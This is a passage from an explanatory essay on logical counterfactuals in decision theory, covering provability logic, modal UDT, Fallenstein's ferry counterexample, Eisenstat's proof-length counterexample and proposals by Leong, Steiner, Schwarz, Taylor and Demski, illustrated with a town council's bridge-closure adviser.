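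People usually cope well with strange beliefs about what they won't do. In the comments under *Decision Theory*, Demski imagines someone who knows they will take the $10 and thinks they would have to be blind to take the $5. The belief is absurd but harmless, because they still take the $10. The five-and-ten agent has an equally absurd belief about the better option, and Demski thinks it would be hard for a human to get into that position.

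An adviser may make it easier for a bad prediction to go untested. If the adviser is nearly sure that the council will refuse to close the bridge, it may infer that any closure would be due to a collapse, and so predict that closing the bridge would lead to disaster. A council that believes this will refuse, and nobody will find out whether an ordinary closure would have gone well.

Demski and Garrabrant consider making an agent occasionally try every action, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what each one does. Garrabrant notes in the comments that some actions, such as an agent shutting itself off, can't be undone. A random trial can also have different results from a settled policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an excellent judge of character is interviewing applicants for a security guard job. The interviewer may not foresee a theft committed on a random impulse, or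 may not think a single lapse worth punishing, but would turn down an applicant who steals as a rule. Similarly, if a town closed its bridge for one randomly chosen week, drivers might put up with the delay, but a long closure announced in advance would lead some of them to change jobs or move house.

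## A definition by proof, and a case it gets wrong

A search for proofs can recommend Med to the program that always plays Low, because PA refutes "the program plays Med" and a refuted statement implies anything. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein has the adviser check that PA can't rule out an action before accepting that the action leads to an outcome. This check handles the program that always plays Low, and it allows a short proof that one kind of agent always chooses well. But Fallenstein also found a case where every action passes the check and the answer still seems wrong.

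### A logic of what PA can prove

Fallenstein works in the provability logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb. GL is ordinary propositional logic with one extra symbol, □, which means "PA proves". If A is the sentence "the software closes the bridge", then □A means PA proves that it does, and □¬A means PA proves that it doesn't. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ means PA is consistent.

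As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets it out, GL adds one rule and two axioms to ordinary logic:

- If GL proves A, it also proves □A.
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If PA proves an implication and its "if" part, it proves the "then" part.
- □(□A → A) → □A. This is Löb's theorem, written as an axiom.

The axioms do not include □A → A, even though whatever PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □A → A only for sentences A that it can already prove. To see why, suppose PA proves □A → A. Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to □B → A, or "if PA proves B, then A".

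1. If PA proves B, it also proves □B → A, because the two are equivalent.
2. If PA proves B, it also proves that it does, so it proves □B.
3. So if PA proves B, it proves A. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which means that it proves □B → □A.
4. We assumed that PA proves □A → A, so PA proves □B → A.
5. That sentence is equivalent to B, so PA proves B, and therefore also □B.
6. From □B and □B → A, PA proves A.

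In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, verified this result by computer in Lean. Solovay's result is useful because a program can always decide whether GL proves a formula, though long formulas may take a long time, whereas no program can decide in general what PA proves.

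GL also handles the circularity of an agent that acts on proofs about its own action. *A primer on provability logic* describes the fixed point theorem, which covers sentences defined in terms of themselves. If every mention of the sentence in its own definition is inside a □, the definition has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and a program can compute it. For example, if p is defined as "PA does not prove p", the solution is ¬□⊥, which means "PA is consistent".

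### When an action leads to an outcome

Let A₁, A₂ and so on stand for "the actor takes action 1", "the actor takes action 2" and so on. Let U₁ stand for "the best outcome occurs", U₂ for "the second-best outcome occurs", and so on down to the worst. GL has to prove that exactly one of the actions and exactly one of the outcomes occurs. Under Fallenstein's definition, action i leads to outcome j if

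GL proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, and GL does not prove ¬Aᵢ.

An adviser that applies this to an action can get three results:

| What GL proves about the action | Result |
| --- | --- |
| It implies one particular outcome, and GL can't refute it | The action leads to that outcome |
| The actor does not take it | No answer, because there are too few counterfactuals |
| Neither of these | No answer, because the counterfactuals are ambiguous |

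"Too few" and "ambiguous" refer to models of PA, which Fallenstein uses as the imagined worlds. A model is a mathematical structure where all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, and others contain the whole numbers plus some infinitely large elements. Whatever PA proves holds in every model. If PA can't prove that the actor doesn't take an action, the actor takes it in at least one model. If there is no such model, the adviser has nothing to examine, and if the outcome differs between the models where the actor takes the action, the adviser can't pick one outcome.

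For the program that always plays Low, GL refutes Hi and Med at once. The definition gives no answer for either and correctly assigns Low a payoff of 1. This is better than recommending Med.

The same thing happens with nearly every real program, though, because PA can prove the output of any run that finishes. The definition therefore gives no answer about any action that such a program doesn't take. A council might ask what would happen if its traffic software closed the bridge tonight. If the software was going to leave the bridge open, the council would get an error. The definition can answer questions about untaken actions only when PA can't prove what the actor will do, as with an agent that has a halting oracle and acts on whether certain proofs exist.

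Ambiguity can arise even for the action the actor takes. Suppose a program always takes action 1, which gives a good outcome if and only if PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the outcome will be good. It can't prove that the outcome will be bad either, because that would be false.

### A short proof that modal UDT chooses well

Modal UDT is Vladimir Slepnev's version of updateless decision theory, written in GL. It searches in the same way as GlobalUDT, but for proofs about its own actions. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome j it tries the actions in order, starting with action 1. It takes the first action i for which GL proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, or a default action if there is none.

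Fallenstein calls an actor and its world "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome under the definition. In that case, an actor is optimal if no other action leads to a better outcome than the one it takes. Modal UDT is always optimal in fully informative cases:

1. Let j be the best outcome that any action leads to.
2. To stop at a better outcome, the search would need a proof that some action implies it. GL can't refute any of the actions, so that action would lead to the better outcome, which contradicts step 1.
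3. When the search reaches outcome j, at least one action provably implies it. The agent takes the first such action.
4. GL proves only truths, so the agent gets outcome j.

Fallenstein extends the result to cases where GL refutes one of the actions. The search then stops at the best outcome and the agent gets that outcome, as happens when GlobalUDT is applied to itself.

Fallenstein fairly describes the theorem as rather trivial. Modal UDT chooses its action based on what GL can prove about each one, and the theorem's standard of optimality relies on the same proofs. If those proofs are a poor guide to what an action would do, the agent will choose badly, but its choice will still count as optimal under the theorem.

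### Comparing the actor with other actors

In an earlier result, modal UDT was judged by physical counterfactuals, that is, by whether a different agent in its place would have done better. Every agent fails that standard on some decision problem. For any program, one can construct an "evil" problem that computes what that program would do, gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does the same, and gives the best outcome to any agent that does something else. The problem is fair in that the outcome depends only on what an agent does, not on how it decides. The targeted program still gets the second-best outcome, while a one-line program that takes another action gets the best.

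Suppose a program sends a town's traffic down one of two roads, and protesters use a copy of the program to predict its choice and block that road. If the council replaced the program with one that chose the other road, drivers would get through. But if the original program had chosen the other road, the protesters' copy would have chosen it too, and they would have blocked it.

When the targeted program is modal UDT, Fallenstein's definition gives the second answer. GL proves that the program and its copy agree, so both choices lead to a blocked road. On this view, the program could not have done better. That doesn't help a council that can buy other software, which should ask the physical question instead.

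Modal UDT can do well on the physical comparison if it has enough mathematical knowledge. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* considers problems that GL can prove to be fair in this sense. On any such problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a given rival that GL can describe, if modal UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets. A version with strong enough extra axioms can therefore do well on the evil problem aimed at the plain version, but it fails on another evil problem aimed at the stronger version.

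### The ferry that would have been running

Fallenstein's counterexample is an abstract version of the five-and-ten problem, but it can be told as a story about the bridge. Modal UDT must decide whether to close the bridge tonight (action 1) or leave it open (action 2). A ferry company with a halting oracle reads the program's code, and sends its crew home if and only if PA proves that the program won't close the bridge. The outcomes, from best to worst, are:

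1. The program closes the bridge and the ferry runs: P₁ = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁.
2. The program leaves the bridge open: P₂ = a₂.
3. The program closes the bridge and there is no ferry: P₃ = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁.

Here a₁ and a₂ stand for the actions of whichever program is in charge. PA proves only truths, so if a program closes the bridge, PA can't prove that it won't. The crew is then at work, and the town gets the best outcome. A one-line program that always closes the bridge would get this outcome every night. But modal UDT leaves the bridge open, because GL proves that closing it leads to the worst outcome.

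The proof starts from a strange sentence, which we can call S:

A₁ → □¬A₁

In words, if the program closes the bridge, then PA proves that it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, GL proves S if it can prove □S → S. It can do so as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves S. Closing the bridge when PA proves that the program won't is outcome 3 by definition, so PA also proves A₁ → U₃.
2. Suppose also that the program closes the bridge. PA easily proves A₂ → U₂, so the search must stop by the time it checks action 2 for outcome 2. To have chosen action 1 before then, the program must have found a proof of A₁ → U₁ or A₁ → U₂.
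3. Either way, PA proves that closing the bridge implies two different outcomes. Only one outcome can occur, so PA proves ¬A₁.
4. So if PA proves S, then A₁ implies □¬A₁, which is S itself.

GL therefore proves S. Since A₁ and □¬A₁ together make up outcome 3, GL also proves A₁ → U₃. The program leaves the bridge open, because if it closed the bridge, S would imply that PA had proved a falsehood.

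An adviser that applies Fallenstein's definition finds no problem here. GL proves that leaving the bridge open implies outcome 2, and it can't refute that action, because the program takes it. GL also proves that closing the bridge implies outcome 3, and it can't refute that action either. If it could, it would also prove A₁ → U₁, the first thing the program checks, and the program would close the bridge. So both actions have an answer, the case is fully informative, and the theorem certifies that leaving the bridge open is optimal.

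This failure matters more than the one we already knew about, that agents do badly on their own evil problems. Fallenstein points out that on an evil problem, the definition matches the intuition that the same program would have fared no better with another action. When PA can't prove what the actions lead to, the definition gives an error. In the ferry case it gives no error, and the adviser would state as proven that a closure would cut off the town.

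### The worlds in which the program closes the bridge

We can find out where the definition gets its answer by using GL's possible worlds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. For this problem, the worlds can be sorted into levels. No world is accessible from level 0, only level 0 is accessible from level 1, both of those are accessible from level 2, and so on. Modal UDT's search then goes as follows:

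| Level | First implication the program finds | Action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Closing implies outcome 1, because everything counts as provable | Closes the bridge | 3 |
| 1 | Leaving it open implies outcome 1, because the program does so in no accessible world | Leaves it open | 2 |
| 2 and above | Leaving it open implies outcome 2 | Leaves it open | 2 |

The real world behaves like the higher levels. The program closes the bridge only at level 0, where PA proves everything, so it closes the bridge exactly when PA is inconsistent.

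PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule this out, and there are models of PA where it happens. In these models, some infinitely large element passes PA's test for encoding a proof of a contradiction, though no real proof of one exists. By the same test, PA also "proves" that the program won't close the bridge. The ferry crew has gone home, and a closure is a disaster.

This is much like the agent that takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray strikes it. The adviser predicts harm from whatever would have made the actor take the action, not from the action itself. Fallenstein attributes this problem to the implicit chicken rule in modal UDT's search. The rule guarantees that the program closes the bridge in some model, but only by making it do so where PA "proves" that it won't.

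A comment under *Third-person counterfactuals* suggests letting the adviser use more axioms than PA has. On this revision, action i leads to outcome j if there is a true sentence φ of GL such that

GL proves φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ), and GL does not prove φ → ¬Aᵢ.

The only statements needed for φ are a series of ever stronger consistency statements, starting with "PA is consistent". This works well in the ambiguous cases the commenters had in mind. For the program whose outcome depends on the consistency of PA, adding "PA is consistent" is enough to prove that action 1 leads to the good outcome.

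The revision doesn't fix the ferry case, because it also allows a φ that adds nothing, so "closing leads to outcome 3" still qualifies. If the adviser insists on assuming that PA is consistent, it can prove that the program leaves the bridge open, and it gets the error for too few counterfactuals. That error is better than a confident wrong answer, but the council still doesn't learn that the ferry would have been running.

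Giving the program the extra axiom helps more. If modal UDT assumes that PA is consistent while the ferry company still reasons in PA alone, the program closes the bridge and gets the best outcome. But if the ferry company also adopts the axiom, the same argument from Löb's theorem works in the stronger theory, and the program again leaves the bridge open.

### Trusting the shorter proof

At a MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured another way to tell genuine consequences from spurious ones. He proposed that if the shortest proof that X implies Y is much shorter than any proof that X implies not-Y, then Y would really have followed from X. The idea is plausible because spurious proofs are usually longer, since they use the actor's code to show that the actor won't do X. Several researchers looked for counterexamples without success, and began to call the conjecture the "trolljecture".

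Sam Eisenstat then found one, which *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents in a simplified form. An agent can take action 2, which pays 5, or action 1, which pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 implies a payoff of 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would presumably have paid 10. But PA proves that it would have paid 0:

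1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then PA must be consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if it has found a proof that action 1 implies 10. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and therefore that it gets 10.
3. Since PA is consistent, it can't also refute the supposition in step 1. Adding that supposition to PA therefore gives a consistent theory.
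4. This reasoning took place inside the enlarged theory, which has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must be inconsistent.
5. So PA refutes the supposition. If the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

PA cannot prove that action 1 would give something other than 0, because in models where PA is inconsistent, the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. By Garrabrant's test, 0 is therefore the genuine consequence of action 1, and so is the inconsistency of PA, as though the agent could make PA inconsistent by choosing that action.

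The counterexample holds even when both proofs exist. If the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n, PA can prove both that action 1 implies 0 and that it implies 10. The length of the first proof grows only with the logarithm of n. The second proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

The argument goes wrong at step 2, which reasons backwards from the action to the search that caused it. That inference is logically valid, but it isn't what people mean by "if the agent had taken action 1". An intervention in a causal model would cut the link between the search and the action. Eisenstat's post argues that nobody yet has a good equivalent of that cut for logical reasoning. Demski recounts in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that Eisenstat later used a related puzzle, Troll Bridge, to argue for decision theories that rely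 on some kind of counterfactual, whether physical, logical or other.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the conjecture, this time explicitly for third-person counterfactuals. The adviser assumes the action along with things it firmly believes, such as the consistency of PA, even if the combination is contradictory. It then scores each claim between 0 and 1 by comparing the length of the claim's shortest proof with the length of the shortest proof of its denial. In Eisenstat's example, a payoff of 10 can now be proved in a few lines from action 1 and the consistency of PA. The rival argument is longer because it requires the whole of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so a payoff of 10 gets the high score.

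Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too, but didn't consider it deep, because it is easy to write down statements that are hard to evaluate. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. This gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but they may still be wrong as answers about an action.

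Comparing proof lengths is also least informative when the actor is simple. In the revived version, a short proof of a contradiction keeps every score away from 0 and 1, because every claim and its denial then have short proofs. A mathematician can say a fair amount about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because refuting that assumption takes a very long proof. But if we assume that the program that always plays Low plays Hi, the refutation is only about as long as the program, which is one line.

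## Changing what the adviser knows about the actor

If an adviser has read the one-line program that always plays Low, it knows the program won't play Hi, so "if the program played Hi" contradicts what it knows. Several researchers keep the logic unchanged and instead change what the adviser knows about the program, so that playing Hi becomes possible again. They then have to specify which parts of that knowledge may change.

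### Forgetting what the actor will do

Leong's proposal in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* starts from a problem with interventions that change only a person's act. If we imagine a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperating and change nothing else, they are the kind of person who defects up to the moment of decision, and then they magically cooperate. Leong calls this a decision counterfactual and regards it as an approximation to a raw counterfactual, which is a consistent alternative where the person's character and history fit the act. Making the whole past fit is too much work in practice. The approximation is harmless unless changing the past would affect something important to the problem, such as a prediction somebody has already made about the act.

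Sometimes what the adviser knows is consistent with only one action. Leong's rule is to erase some of this knowledge until several actions are consistent with the rest, then compare those actions. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and otherwise takes the ten. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0, so it takes the ten. The agent can't construct a spurious proof, because it has forgotten the code that the proof would use. Leong describes the chicken rule as a trick for acting as though one had forgotten.

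For the program that always plays Low, the adviser forgets the program's single line of code. It then knows only that the program plays Hi, Med or Low, for a payoff of 3, 2 or 1 respectively, so it recommends Hi. In the variant where a second copy writes part of the payoff list, Leong would replace the original program with the altered one everywhere it runs. The list then gives 1 for whatever the two copies choose, so no choice is better than another.

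Two ways of forgetting can both leave the adviser with consistent beliefs but lead it to opposite advice. Suppose the council closes a bridge if and only if its engineers report that it is weak. The engineers are always right, and they have reported that this bridge is sound. The adviser knows all this, so it considers a closure impossible. To evaluate a closure, it could forget the council's rule and keep the report. The bridge is then sound whatever the council does, with a 1% chance of failure if closed and 2% if left open, so the adviser recommends closing it. It could instead forget the report and keep the rule. A closure then implies that the bridge is weak and has a 10% chance of failure, while leaving it open implies that it is sound and has a 2% chance, so the adviser recommends leaving it open.

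Leong writes mostly about forgetting information about the agent, which would favour dropping the council's rule. But Leong's main test case favours dropping the engineers' report instead. A perfect predictor puts $1 million in a transparent box if and only if it foresees that you will take only that box on seeing the money. A second box holds $1,000. If you can see the million, you must be someone who takes only the transparent box, so there is nothing to decide. Leong erases both your choice and your sight of the money, which leaves two consistent possibilities. Either you take only the transparent box and get the million, or you take both, find the transparent one empty, and get $1,000. Forgetting the money in the box is much like forgetting the engineers' report.

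Unlike the piers, which don't depend on what the council would choose, the predictor's action depends on what you would choose. An adviser needs to know this difference before it can decide what to erase, and can't infer it from the requirement of consistency. Leong also became dissatisfied with erasure, and *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* describes having to forget the full box as the part that always felt shaky and concludes that erasure is not the best way to frame the problem.

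Erasing too much of what we know about the agent causes a different problem. In another of Leong's examples, an agent that takes one box then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that takes both chooses between nothing and $10 million. If we forget that the agent wants money, we no longer know what it will choose later, so taking one box has no definite value. Leong solves this by comparing complete policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy that starts with both boxes earns $10,001,000, and the best that starts with one earns $1,002,000. The council could do the same for the repair that needs twelve monthly votes by asking about a policy for the whole year.

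The adviser must also forget the same things about every option. *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* discusses when such comparisons are fair, using a trial that gives aspirin to one group and not to another. In the original bridge example, suppose that when the adviser considers a closure, it forgets that the council will refuse, but when it considers leaving the bridge open, it remembers. The chance of failure is then 2.8% with the closure and 3.0% without it, so the repair seems hardly worth doing. The chances are 2.8% and 9.6% if the adviser forgets the refusal in both cases, and 1.2% and 3.0% if it uses the refusal as evidence about the piers in both.

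Demski faces a similar choice about people who act alike. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Nick Beckstead asks how many other votes a voter in a presidential election should expect to change along with their own. Demski would forget "some" relevant information before estimating how strongly the votes are correlated. Forgetting this information usually makes the correlation much stronger. Demski calls deciding how much information to use a basic problem for updateless decision theory.

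A commenter on *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* sees the range of possible edits as design freedom. That is reasonable for an engineer building a system, who can test the results, but a council that doesn't know which edit its adviser made may get advice about the wrong bridge.

### A simpler model of the actor

Charlie Steiner would let the adviser keep its detailed knowledge but answer from a simpler model. An agent may know that its code won't take action X and still ask what would happen if it did. Steiner suggests treating this as a question about a model that lumps the contradictory details into one node. In that model, the agent takes X, its code returns X, and perhaps even its programmers don't see X as a bug.

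For the program that always plays Low, the model has a node for "the program's choice" with three settings, and setting it to Hi yields 3. For the bridge, one node might contain the councillors' votes, the minutes and the clerk's signature, which all change together, so the adviser doesn't have to explain a closed bridge by supposing somebody forged the minutes. Steiner thinks an AI with good approximate models might handle such questions without a special theory, and that people seem to handle them much the same way.

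*Special-science counterfactuals* draws on the special sciences, such as biology and economics, to answer the philosophical problem about determinism, as an alternative to Lewis's small miracles and to changing the initial conditions. A description of every atom in the council chamber may allow only one result, while a description of the members and their opinions allows several. People normally use the second kind of description when they ask about a vote.

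But a simple model that forecasts well may be unsuitable for giving advice. About 82% of the closed bridges in the original example are weak, so a forecaster that has to save space could reasonably merge "closed" and "weak" into one node. If an adviser then switches that node to "closed", the piers in the model weaken too. Steiner's proposal needs a way to separate the causes of the closure from its effects. An AI might learn to do this from experience with repairs, but not simply by getting better at predicting which bridges fail.

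### Supposing a different kind of actor

In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent considers what would follow if its decision function gave a different output. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on FDT, asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* why anyone needs to suppose such a mathematical falsehood. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." This is an ordinary supposition even if the agent will choose B, because there are possible agents who choose A.

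An adviser can easily put this in the third person by saying that some programs play Hi and that a program of that kind earns 3. This is close to Fallenstein's physical counterfactual, except that the program would have been of the other kind all along, so any copy protesters had made of it would be too.

Schwarz has good reasons for avoiding the impossible supposition. An agent that supposes a false mathematical statement while staying certain of basic arithmetic is certain of facts that refute its supposition, so its beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same if it gave a different output for one. In the traffic software example, it is unclear whether a program that closed this bridge tonight would also close the next one, which has equally heavy traffic.

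Supposing another kind of program doesn't settle that last question. One possible program closes every bridge with this much traffic, and another closes this bridge tonight as a special exception. Both are consistent, and "the kind that closes the bridge" could mean either.

The problem is worse with people. The councils that close their bridges include cautious ones, ones with money to spend, and ones that have just found cracks. If the adviser treats the kind of council as evidence, it gets 8.4% again. It could instead imagine more cautious councillors and keep the piers as they are, which gives 2.8% with the usual figures. But caution is a lasting trait, and cautious councillors might have repaired the bridge ten years ago, so this supposition can change much more of the past than the council intended.

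Changing what the adviser knows about the actor sometimes changes the situation the council asked about. Suppose hackers have locked the council's traffic software and want a small payment, and they rarely attack councils that they expect to refuse. The council asks what would happen if it refused to pay. An adviser that imagines a council that tends to refuse may answer that the attack would probably never have happened. Schwarz makes the same complaint about FDT's advice to blackmail victims. Once the blackmail has happened, the victim can no longer avoid it, and Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay a dollar to escape ruin.

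Two posts from July 2026 dispute what justifies refusing in such a case. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that becoming an agent who refuses is easy to justify, because such agents face fewer threats. It says that justifying refusal by someone who is already under threat and never made a commitment requires a claim about reality. The claim could be that the victim's choice affects other branches of reality, that it makes the present situation impossible, or that the victim is an abstract computation that determines whether the threat ever happens. The post expresses sympathy for these claims, and the summary of the series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, announces an argument that the necessary metaphysics is true.

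Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, replies that it is unclear which metaphysics would fit logical counterfactuals. One can believe that all possible worlds exist, but believing that all impossible worlds exist too seems to make no sense.

The other post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, tries to reach FDT's recommendations in a less contentious way. In its proposal, people make a general commitment, as early as they can, to act in whatever way it would have been good to have committed to. They keep this commitment out of loyalty to their earlier selves, so they don't have to believe they can change the past. According to a note to the post, however, they still need correct counterfactuals to work out which commitments are good, for instance when they deal with an agent that is similar but not identical to them.

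An outside adviser can avoid much of this dispute. It can report that councils with a policy of refusing suffer fewer attacks, without making claims about impossible realities. It can also report what will probably happen to this council if it refuses today. The council needs the first answer when it writes its policy and the second once its software is locked.

### No facts, or different code

One of the alternatives Taylor offers in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened, only the actor's uncertainty about what it will do.

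On this view, the answer about the program that always plays Low depends on what the asker knows. Someone who has seen only the payoff list can still reason that Hi would imply a payoff of 3. For someone who has read the program, every claim about what Hi would imply is trivially true, because the program never plays Hi. A commenter replies that this relativism isn't serious, because whoever knows more is more right. That holds for forecasts, but it has an odd result for advice, since the adviser that knows most about the actor has the fewest options left to compare.

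An adviser could get round this by answering from the point of view of councillors who are still unsure how they will vote, and leaving out its own forecast of the vote. This amounts to Leong's forgetting, with the adviser using what the councillors don't know to decide what to leave out. It works less well if the councillors have already made up their minds.

Taylor has come to prefer a second view, that an actor's source code depends on its policy, meaning the action it would take after each possible series of observations. If Taylor's robot, whose code A returns X, had taken action Y, its code would have been different, say B, and it would have seen B when it looked. No world contains code A returning Y, so there is no contradiction. Spurious proofs also fail, because they rely on A returning X, and an agent that considers taking Y no longer assumes that its code is A.

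If the program that always plays Low had played Hi, it would have been a different program and would have earned 3. When a second copy helps write the payoff list, the payoff depends on where that copy came from. It would be 1 if someone made the copy from the actor's code, because the copy would change too, and 3 if someone wrote the copy separately, because it would stay the same. This is better than simply choosing between the two answers, because the adviser can investigate the copy's history.

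The view doesn't determine what B is. Suppose the council's software closes the bridge when the wind is above 80 km/h, and tonight's wind is 60 km/h. A program that closes the bridge tonight might have a threshold of 50 km/h, in which case drivers would be used to closures and the bus company would have a timetable for windy nights. Or it might contain an exception for tonight alone, and buses would arrive at the barriers. A commenter suggests always choosing a program that differs from the original only in the present situation. Taylor accepts this as one way to apply the view, and admits that the lack of a unique B is a theoretical problem, though it makes no difference in most decision problems.

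In the comments, Demski objects that if the code were different, the programmers must have done something different, and there must be a reason for that too. Taylor agrees that changing the code implies changes to the past, which may trace back to different random events, initial conditions or even laws of physics. Demski worries that the resulting worlds will be too strange to guide a decision.

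Demski's example is an agent that repeatedly chooses between left, which always gives a reward of 10, and right, which gives 5. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine code that goes right despite everything the agent has learned. Worlds with such code might be unusual in other ways, and going right might give 100 in some of them. Demski imagines code with an exception that makes it go right whenever it has gone right in at most a tenth of its turns. If about a tenth of the worlds with exceptions like this have very high rewards, the agent may find one of these worlds attractive and copy its exception. The agent then goes right about once every ten turns and averages 9.5 instead of 10, without ever finding the large reward.

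Taylor replies that the alternative is stranger, because under a logical counterfactual a perfect maximiser goes right when left is obviously better. Taylor also compares the example to the Smoking Lesion and expects policy-dependent code to have a lot in common with conditioning. This supports Demski's objection, at least for an adviser. With either method, the adviser looks for whatever would explain an unlikely act and then gives advice about a world containing that explanation, as with the town that bans cars because of a fuel shortage. Choosing the smallest change to the code avoids this by cutting the act off from its likely causes, much as an intervention does.

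### Learning counterfactuals from experience

Demski's own proposal, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, requires less of the imagined world. Demski compares counterfactuals to probabilities. Probability theory allows many different beliefs about tomorrow's weather but rules out some combinations of them. Similarly, an agent may start with almost any beliefs about what its actions would lead to, within certain constraints. One constraint is that if B would lead to A, and B happens, then A must happen. The agent can therefore test a counterfactual by carrying out its "if" part.

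Demski also argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional expectations. If the two differ, someone can offer the agent a set of bets that it finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. But the agent shouldn't calculate the counterfactuals from the conditionals, because of the Troll Bridge puzzle. In this puzzle, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is, but if it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. An agent that conditions on crossing can use Löb's theorem, as in the five-and-ten problem, to prove that crossing leads to −10, so it never crosses.

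Suppose the agent instead acts on a separate belief that crossing would earn it 10. The argument from Löb's theorem starts by assuming that a proof of disaster exists. Under this assumption, the agent's conditional expectation becomes −10, but its separate belief can stay at 10, so it still crosses. Because it crosses for a good reason, the troll does nothing, and the argument fails. Without a proof of disaster, the conditional expectation also stays at 10. The two expectations therefore agree in reality, although they differ under the argument's assumption.

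Demski wants the agent's learning from experience to make them agree, and uses a version of the predictor's boxes to show what can prevent this. A small box holds $1, and a big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the big one. Under one hypothesis, the choice doesn't affect the contents, so an agent that thinks it is equally likely to take the big box or both expects $5 from taking the big box and $6 from taking both. Under a rival hypothesis, taking the big box yields $10 and taking both yields $1.

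Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. The first hypothesis now implies that it would have got $11 by taking both. No observation can refute this, because the agent didn't take both. If the first hypothesis dominates the agent's beliefs, a bet that both boxes would have yielded only $1 is probably lost permanently, even though it was right.

Demski would prefer something like a conditional bet, which returns the stake if the agent doesn't take the action. Hypotheses then gain or lose influence only through predictions about actions the agent takes. The rival hypothesis is correct whichever action the agent takes, so it should eventually win. Demski hasn't constructed a full version of this method and thinks it would probably still need the chicken rule.

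This method never corrects beliefs about an act that nobody tries, because every bet on that act is refunded. Results from the program that always plays Low can confirm that Low pays 1, but an adviser can go on believing forever that Hi pays 3, or that it pays 0, unless it has other evidence such as the payoff list. Similarly, if the council never closes its bridge, the bets won't correct a forecast of what would follow a closure, whether it is 3% or 90%.

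Forced trials would eventually include pressing a button that destroys the world, so Demski wants the agent to experiment only when the information seems worth the risk. A council might close its bridge for a weekend to study the traffic, but it wouldn't demolish the bridge to study the effects. However, an agent that wrongly believes a useful experiment would be catastrophic won't run it, and so won't learn what it needs. Demski suggests that people could help by correcting the agent's beliefs about untried actions. They couldn't check every belief, but they could concentrate on those that look badly wrong. For example, an engineer might correct a forecast that a repair would weaken the bridge's piers.

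An outside adviser has a problem even when the act is common. Conditional bets on closed bridges settle at 8.4%, which is the insurer's answer. Demski thinks that conditioning and causal reasoning disagree less often than people suppose, and says in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that they give the same answer to the Smoking Lesion. In the same exchange, Garrabrant appeals to the tickle defence. But an adviser that doesn't know the council's reasons would still learn the 8.4% very accurately and give it to the council.

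### Explaining counterfactuals with counterfactuals

Leong has since moved away from erasure, partly because people don't construct counterfactuals only by forgetting things, and now argues that nobody can explain what a counterfactual is without using counterfactuals. Leong rejects Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours, and concludes that counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction. They may be built into the way people think, in which case we can't think without them, so we can only describe how the world looks through them. Or they may be a tool that people adopted because it was useful. But showing that it is useful requires imagining people using other tools and facing other circumstances, which is itself counterfactual reasoning.

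One reply is that we may need counterfactuals to justify using them, but it doesn't follow that we need them to define what they are. Pearl's method looks like a definition that avoids the circularity, since a computer can replace a line in a set of equations and run the result without any concept of what might have been. Leong answers that a machine can manipulate the symbols, but we can't understand what it is doing without thoughts such as "if it receives this input, it will produce that output." The idea of an intervention also seems to imply that somebody could have intervened or not.

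Another reply is that people construct counterfactuals, but base them on causal processes that exist whether or not anyone imagines alternatives. For example, the laws governing concrete and floods limit what can sensibly be said about a repaired bridge. This reply explains why some counterfactuals are better than others, but it doesn't settle which alternative to the council's vote the adviser should consider.

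One can also accept the circle and reply that it isn't special, since people can't justify logic without using logic, or memory without relying on memory, yet they use both successfully. This seems the best reply. An adviser can begin with judgments that nearly everyone shares, such as that a match would not have lit under water, and use them to check and improve its other judgments. In the discussion of *What makes counterfactuals comparable?*, Leong suggests that several properties make people more or less willing to accept an imagined situation as a valid counterfactual, and that each person decides how much weight to give each property.

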